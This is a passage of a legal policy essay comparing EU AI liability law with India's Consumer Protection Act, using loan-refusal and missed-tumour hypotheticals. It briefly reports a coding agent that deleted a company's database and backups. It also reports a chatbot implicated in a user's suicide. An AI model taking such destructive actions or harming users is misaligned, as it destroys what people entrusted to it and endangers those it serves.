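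Applicants also have some rights without the proposal. If the bias concerns race or sex, EU equality law already moves the burden of proof to the bank once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. Data protection law, which the revised directive leaves untouched, gives people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions and to compensation for breaches. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in an Austrian case about a credit check, that the right to information includes an explanation of how the system used the person's data. But an applicant who has seen only their own refusal will struggle to show how the model treats other people. The proposal's disclosure rules would have helped most with this, but also where the model made a plain mistake or the bias fell on a group that equality law does not protect.

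### The dispute over the withdrawal

The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, citing no foreseeable agreement on the text. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025 and links it to European worries about over-regulation that followed the US turn towards deregulation. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also mentions pressure from big technology companies after the 2024 US election, but adds that the directive "was always on shaky ground in Europe". Both explanations could be true, since a proposal with firm support from national governments would probably have survived the pressure.

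There was a reasonable case for dropping the proposed AI Liability Directive. People whom AI physically injures can now use the revised Product Liability Directive, which offers them similar help with evidence and does not require them to prove fault. The proposal was also a weak way to harmonise the law. Li and Schütte warned in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that differences between member states on the substance of liability might stop it from achieving much. They believed that the AI Act needs an effective remedy alongside it, so they did not call for the proposal's withdrawal, but they doubted that it would provide such a remedy in the short run.

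Their point also weakens the European Commission's economic argument. The Commission estimated that the directive would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, mainly by reducing legal uncertainty and differences between countries. But a company selling AI in all 27 member states would still have faced 27 definitions of fault and damage. It would have spent less on legal advice about evidence, but working out what it might owe would have been just as complicated.

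Axel Voss, the German politician who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal and argued that it would leave legal uncertainty that suits the largest technology companies. His argument has some merit, because only large companies can afford lawyers in every country. The Commission had warned in 2022 that the national AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned plans to clarify liability. Without an EU law on fault, each of these countries can set its own rules. The risk of differing national rules is smaller than in 2022, however, because the revised Product Liability Directive bars member states from adopting stricter or looser rules on the matters it covers, with a few exceptions.

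Businesses lose more from the withdrawal as victims than as defendants. The revised directive compensates only natural persons, so if the bank's model had wrongly refused a loan to a small company, the company could not claim under it for any kind of loss. The abandoned proposal would have covered both companies and individuals. It would also have required the Commission to collect information on incidents involving AI and then reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance. The Commission must review the revised directive by 9 December 2030, looking at costs, benefits and the availability of product liability insurance. But that review concerns defective products, and the directive doesn't require the Commission to study claims against a hospital or a bank that used a sound model carelessly.

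## What India could take from the EU rules

In the EU, patients have a harder case when the hospital made the mistake than when the AI developer did. India has almost the opposite problem. Its Consumer Protection Act of 2019 gives patients a cheap, well-tested way to claim against a hospital, but the Act's drafters had physical goods in mind, and a claim against the developer could fail at several points. Some EU rules would fill those gaps. India already has versions of others, and its consumer tribunals would struggle to apply a few.

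These tribunals, called consumer commissions, sit at district, state and national level. District commissions could originally hear cases about goods or services that cost up to ₹1 crore (₹10 million), according to PRS Legislative Research's *Consumer Protection Bill 2019*. The government lowered this limit to ₹50 lakh in December 2021. Compensation does not count towards the limit, so a patient who paid ₹5,000 for a scan can claim ₹20 lakh in a district commission. The patient pays no filing fee and does not need a lawyer.

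### What the Act covers

The Act defines a product as an article, goods, a substance or a raw material in gaseous, liquid or solid state, and software has no such state. But the Act also defines "goods" as every kind of movable property, and in a 2004 tax case the Supreme Court held that off-the-shelf software sold on a disc counts as goods. Law School Policy Review similarly suggests treating AI as movable property, which would make it a "good" under India's sale of goods law. The argument is strongest for a scanner sold with the model built in and weakest for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because then the developer never delivers anything to the hospital.

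If the model is not a product, it is probably a service. The Act covers almost any kind of service, so a paying customer could still complain that the service was deficient. But it excludes free services, which is a problem for people who use free chatbots. Jyotishi and Sawant's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?* describes a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. If an Indian user of a free chatbot died in similar circumstances, the family might have no claim under the Act, even though it lists death as a harm.

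The family could cite a 1995 Supreme Court ruling that if a hospital charges some patients and treats others for free, the Act protects both groups, partly because the paying patients fund the free care. Many chatbots also have paying subscribers whose fees help fund the free version. A user who gets a chatbot as part of a paid phone plan has a stronger argument. The EU's revised directive avoids this problem because it covers products supplied commercially even if the user pays nothing. India could do the same by extending the Act to free services that a company funds through advertising, personal data or paid subscriptions, while still excluding charities.

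A claimant must also be a consumer, meaning someone who buys goods or pays for a service, or who uses them with the buyer's approval. The law generally excludes people who buy for a commercial purpose, and bystanders who have neither bought nor used the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. The EU directive protects any individual injured by a defective product. This difference has received less attention than the status of software, but it matters more for bystanders.

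### Manufacturers, service providers and sellers

Section 83 of India's Consumer Protection Act, 2019 allows a person harmed by a defective product to claim against its manufacturer, its seller or a company that provides a service for it, each of which has different duties (Vidhi Judicial, *Sec 82 to 87 Chapter VI (Product Liability) The Consumer Protection Act*). Section 84 lists five grounds for a manufacturer's liability: a manufacturing defect, a defective design, a departure from specifications, a failure to match an express warranty (a specific promise about the product), and inadequate instructions or warnings (Indian Kanoon, *Section 84 in Consumer Protection Act, 2019*).

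None of the five mentions carelessness, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describe the manufacturer's liability as strict. But the Act expressly rules out taking care as a defence only in warranty claims. A developer could still argue that a design is not defective if a careful company would have chosen it.

Service providers are liable on broader grounds, including negligence and consciously withholding information (LawX, *Section 85 of The Consumer Protection Act, 2019*). The definition of a seller is also broad and includes companies that import, install or maintain a product (Squire Patton Boggs, *Product Liability Under the Consumer Protection Act 2019*, 2020). But a seller who did not make the product is liable only in certain situations, for example if it had substantial control over the design or testing, or changed the product in a way that caused the harm. It is also liable if nobody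 can identify the manufacturer or enforce an Indian order against that manufacturer. These provisions cover much of what the EU's rule on importers covers, so India has less need to borrow that rule.

A claimant also cannot sue the seller if someone had misused, altered or modified the product by the time of the harm, according to LawDocs' *Product Liability Consumer Protection Act 2019*. A manufacturer accused of giving inadequate warnings can escape liability if an employer bought the product for a workplace and received the warnings, or if the law reserves the product for experts and the manufacturer took reasonable steps to warn them. Either warning exception could protect the developer of a diagnostic model that gave its instructions only to the hospital.

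In their working paper, Ravindran and co-authors try to fit the AI industry into these categories. According to ThePrint, they suggest that data providers and model developers could count as manufacturers, companies that adapt a model as sellers or service providers, and companies that use a model to serve customers as service providers. They conclude that "technically, the Act seems to cover everyone in the AI chain".

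The Act may not help businesses harmed by AI systems they buy. The paper discusses PocketOS, a software start-up whose founder said in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted its database and backups in nine seconds. The agent came from Cursor and ran on a model from Anthropic. Even if both companies count as manufacturers or service providers, a business like PocketOS is unlikely to count as a consumer because it buys such an agent for a commercial purpose. The Act's product liability rules also exclude commercial and economic loss.

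### The missed tumour in a district commission

The patient's claim against the hospital is fairly strong if the hospital or the radiologist was careless. Paid medical treatment is a service under the Act, and a hospital is liable for its doctors' negligence. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that once a patient makes an initial case of negligence, the hospital must show that it took proper care. If the hospital connected the model to an old scanner that the developer had warned against, the developer's instructions and the scanner's records might be enough for that initial case. The patient would still have to link the scanner to the missed tumour.

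The claim against the developer is much less certain. The hospital bought the model for a commercial purpose, so the patient would have to argue that they benefited from it with the hospital's approval and are a consumer in their own right. A commission would also have to accept that the model is a product. It would have little guidance on either point, because no AI-related consumer case had reached the Indian courts when Ravindran and co-authors wrote their paper.

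If the patient gets past both points, they have to prove a defect. Under the Act, a product is defective if it falls short of what the law or a contract requires, or of what the trader has claimed. Under the EU rules, it can also be defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. The Indian case may therefore depend on the developer's advertising. The model finds 92% of tumours, so the patient can point to a shortfall if the developer advertised 95%. If the developer advertised 90%, the patient needs some other standard, even if the model finds only 80% of tumours in people with tuberculosis scars.

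The claim would probably stall at this point because an expert would have to test the model and the developer would dispute the results. In 2023 the Supreme Court said that consumer commissions, which use a simplified procedure, should not decide complaints that involve highly disputed facts. It had held in 2002 that complexity alone is no reason to send a medical negligence case to the ordinary courts, so a commission could still choose to keep the case. But it could also tell the patient to start again in a civil court, where the claim would usually take longer and cost more.

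### Absolute liability

India also has a stricter rule than anything in the EU directives. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal gas disaster, a factory in Delhi leaked oleum, a form of sulphuric acid that gives off toxic fumes. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, usually cited as a 1987 case, the Supreme Court held that a company engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity must compensate everyone whom an accident harms. Under this rule, called absolute liability, the company cannot rely on the traditional exceptions to strict liability, such as an act of God or sabotage by a stranger.

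Some of the court's reasons apply to AI. It argued that only the company has the resources to discover the dangers and guard against them, which is close to the argument that developers know more about their models than anyone else. It also argued that a company allowed to run a dangerous activity for profit should bear the cost of accidents. The court wanted compensation to rise with a company's size and wealth, so that the amount would deter large companies.

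But absolute liability depends on the activity being dangerous, and a model that finds more tumours than radiologists do makes diagnosis safer. The rule best fits AI systems that control dangerous physical processes. If an AI agent opened the wrong valve at a chemical plant, the plant's owner would already be absolutely liable for the leak, regardless of who or what opened the valve. The rule would change something only if a court extended it to the agent's developer, or decided that a general-purpose model was itself inherently dangerous. Even then, it would probably not help a patient whose tumour was missed.

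### The government's position

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, state that India does not yet need a separate AI law. According to ThePrint, they rely on existing statutes, such as those on consumer protection, information technology and personal data. The personal data law does little for victims, because it lets the state fine companies but gives the people harmed no compensation. Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines, so his working paper partly tests his own committee's premise that existing laws are enough for now.

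The Guidelines also recommend graded liability, based on a company's function, the level of risk and whether the company took due care. It is unclear whether "graded" refers to the fines a regulator imposes or the compensation a victim receives. If careful developers owed less compensation, patients would bear more of the loss, and the Act's product liability rules would become weaker. The Guidelines are not binding, so they cannot change the Act by themselves.

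Financial regulators have been more specific. A Reserve Bank of India committee recommended in 2025 that banks stay liable for their customers' losses from AI, but that the regulator be lenient about a first mistake if the bank had proper safeguards. This separates the two meanings of "graded" well. The securities regulator adopted rules the same year that make firms responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, including tools bought from others. An investor therefore does not have to work out which company's software failed.

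Later measures have mostly dealt with other problems. Mondaq's *India's AI Governance Regime* (2026) reports that amendments to the IT rules in February 2026 targeted synthetic content, such as deepfakes. *Analyzing Liability In 2026 Draft Regulations For Using Artificial Intelligence In Courts* (Meshram and Kumar, 2026) discusses rules for the courts' use of AI. The Digital India Act, which would replace the Information Technology Act and regulate AI more broadly, has been a draft since 2023, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

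### Two proposals for reform

Ravindran and co-authors think the Act "seems adequate" for AI systems that deal directly with consumers. They want government bodies to study the gaps and clarify how the Act overlaps with other laws, and they want India's AI Safety Institute to build technical skills in the consumer commissions. None of this requires new legislation from Parliament. Their view of the Act is reasonable for someone who pays for a chatbot, but it does not settle what protection a patient has when a hospital bought the software.

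Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas would go further and divide liability according to how much control each party had over the AI system, instead of relying only on categories such as manufacturer and service provider. The Act already does this to a small extent by making a seller liable if it had substantial control over the design. The firm argues that if the law does not recognise the different roles, nobody may end up responsible, and companies then have less reason to make their systems safe.

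Control is a good basis for dividing damages between companies, but a poor one for deciding how much the patient can collect from each. Suppose a court finds the developer 60% responsible for the ₹20 lakh loss, the hospital 30% and the radiologist 10%. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the patient receives ₹8 lakh. If they are jointly liable, the patient can collect the full ₹20 lakh from the hospital, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas note that Indian law allows joint liability in principle, but they found no structured method in the statutes for dividing responsibility between AI companies. India could keep joint liability towards the patient and use control to decide afterwards how much each company owes.

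The firm also suggests a safe harbour, which would protect companies that obtain a certificate. This suggestion deserves more suspicion, partly because the report comes from a commercial law firm whose business includes advising companies. A certificate may show that a model performed well on average in last year's tests, but not that this year's update works on patients with tuberculosis scars. If certified developers paid nothing, those patients would bear the loss. It would be safer to treat a certificate as evidence that the developer took care, and to let the patient challenge it.

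### EU evidence rules in a consumer commission

The simplest part of the EU rules for India to borrow is the definition of a product. Gour, in *Can the revised EU product liability directive serve as a blueprint*, argues that the directive offers India a solid foundation, and Daily Excelsior's *EU Product liability directive serve* calls for the Act to cover software and AI. Parliament could do this by adding a few words to the Act's definition of a product. A company that only supplied training scans might escape liability under the directive, because its recitals state that information is not a product. This casts doubt on the Daily Excelsior article's claim that the directive holds data providers accountable along with developers.

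Adding software would not help the patient much unless Parliament also let any injured person bring a product liability claim. It could do both in one short amendment. The patient would then have a clear right to sue the developer, but proving the claim would still be difficult.

The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas recommends rules on disclosure and presumptions of causation, much like the EU's. India's consumer commissions can already order a party to produce documents. If the party refuses, a commission can infer that the documents would have harmed its case, as Indian evidence law allows courts to do. This inference is optional, whereas EU courts must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence. Making the inference mandatory would be a modest change to Indian law and probably a useful one.

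It would be less useful if the developer complied and sent the commission 5,000 pages of test results, because few commissions have anyone who could read them. Under the Act, commissions should try to decide cases within three months, or five if goods need testing, but they often take much longer. The firm proposes starting with dedicated AI benches in existing courts, supported by technical experts, and setting up specialised forums later. Such benches would help with difficult cases, but if they sat only in the largest cities, patients elsewhere would lose much of the convenience of a district commission.

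Presumptions suit a weak tribunal better than disclosure, because they let it reach a decision with less evidence. The broadest EU presumption would change little, however, because Indian civil courts, like Irish ones, already treat a fact as proven if it is more likely than not. The presumption that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule would change more, but only where such rules exist. India regulates diagnostic software as a medical device and, as Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas note, requires it to meet safety and efficacy standards. It has no equivalent of the AI Act to set standards for chatbots or hiring software.

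A ₹15 lakh audit would still be hard to justify for a single claim of ₹20 lakh. But the Act lets consumers with the same interest bring a joint complaint if the commission agrees. If the model missed tumours in 30 patients with tuberculosis scars, they could share one audit for ₹50,000 each. The Central Consumer Protection Authority, a national regulator, can also investigate and file complaints itself, and it would be better placed than any single patient to find the others.
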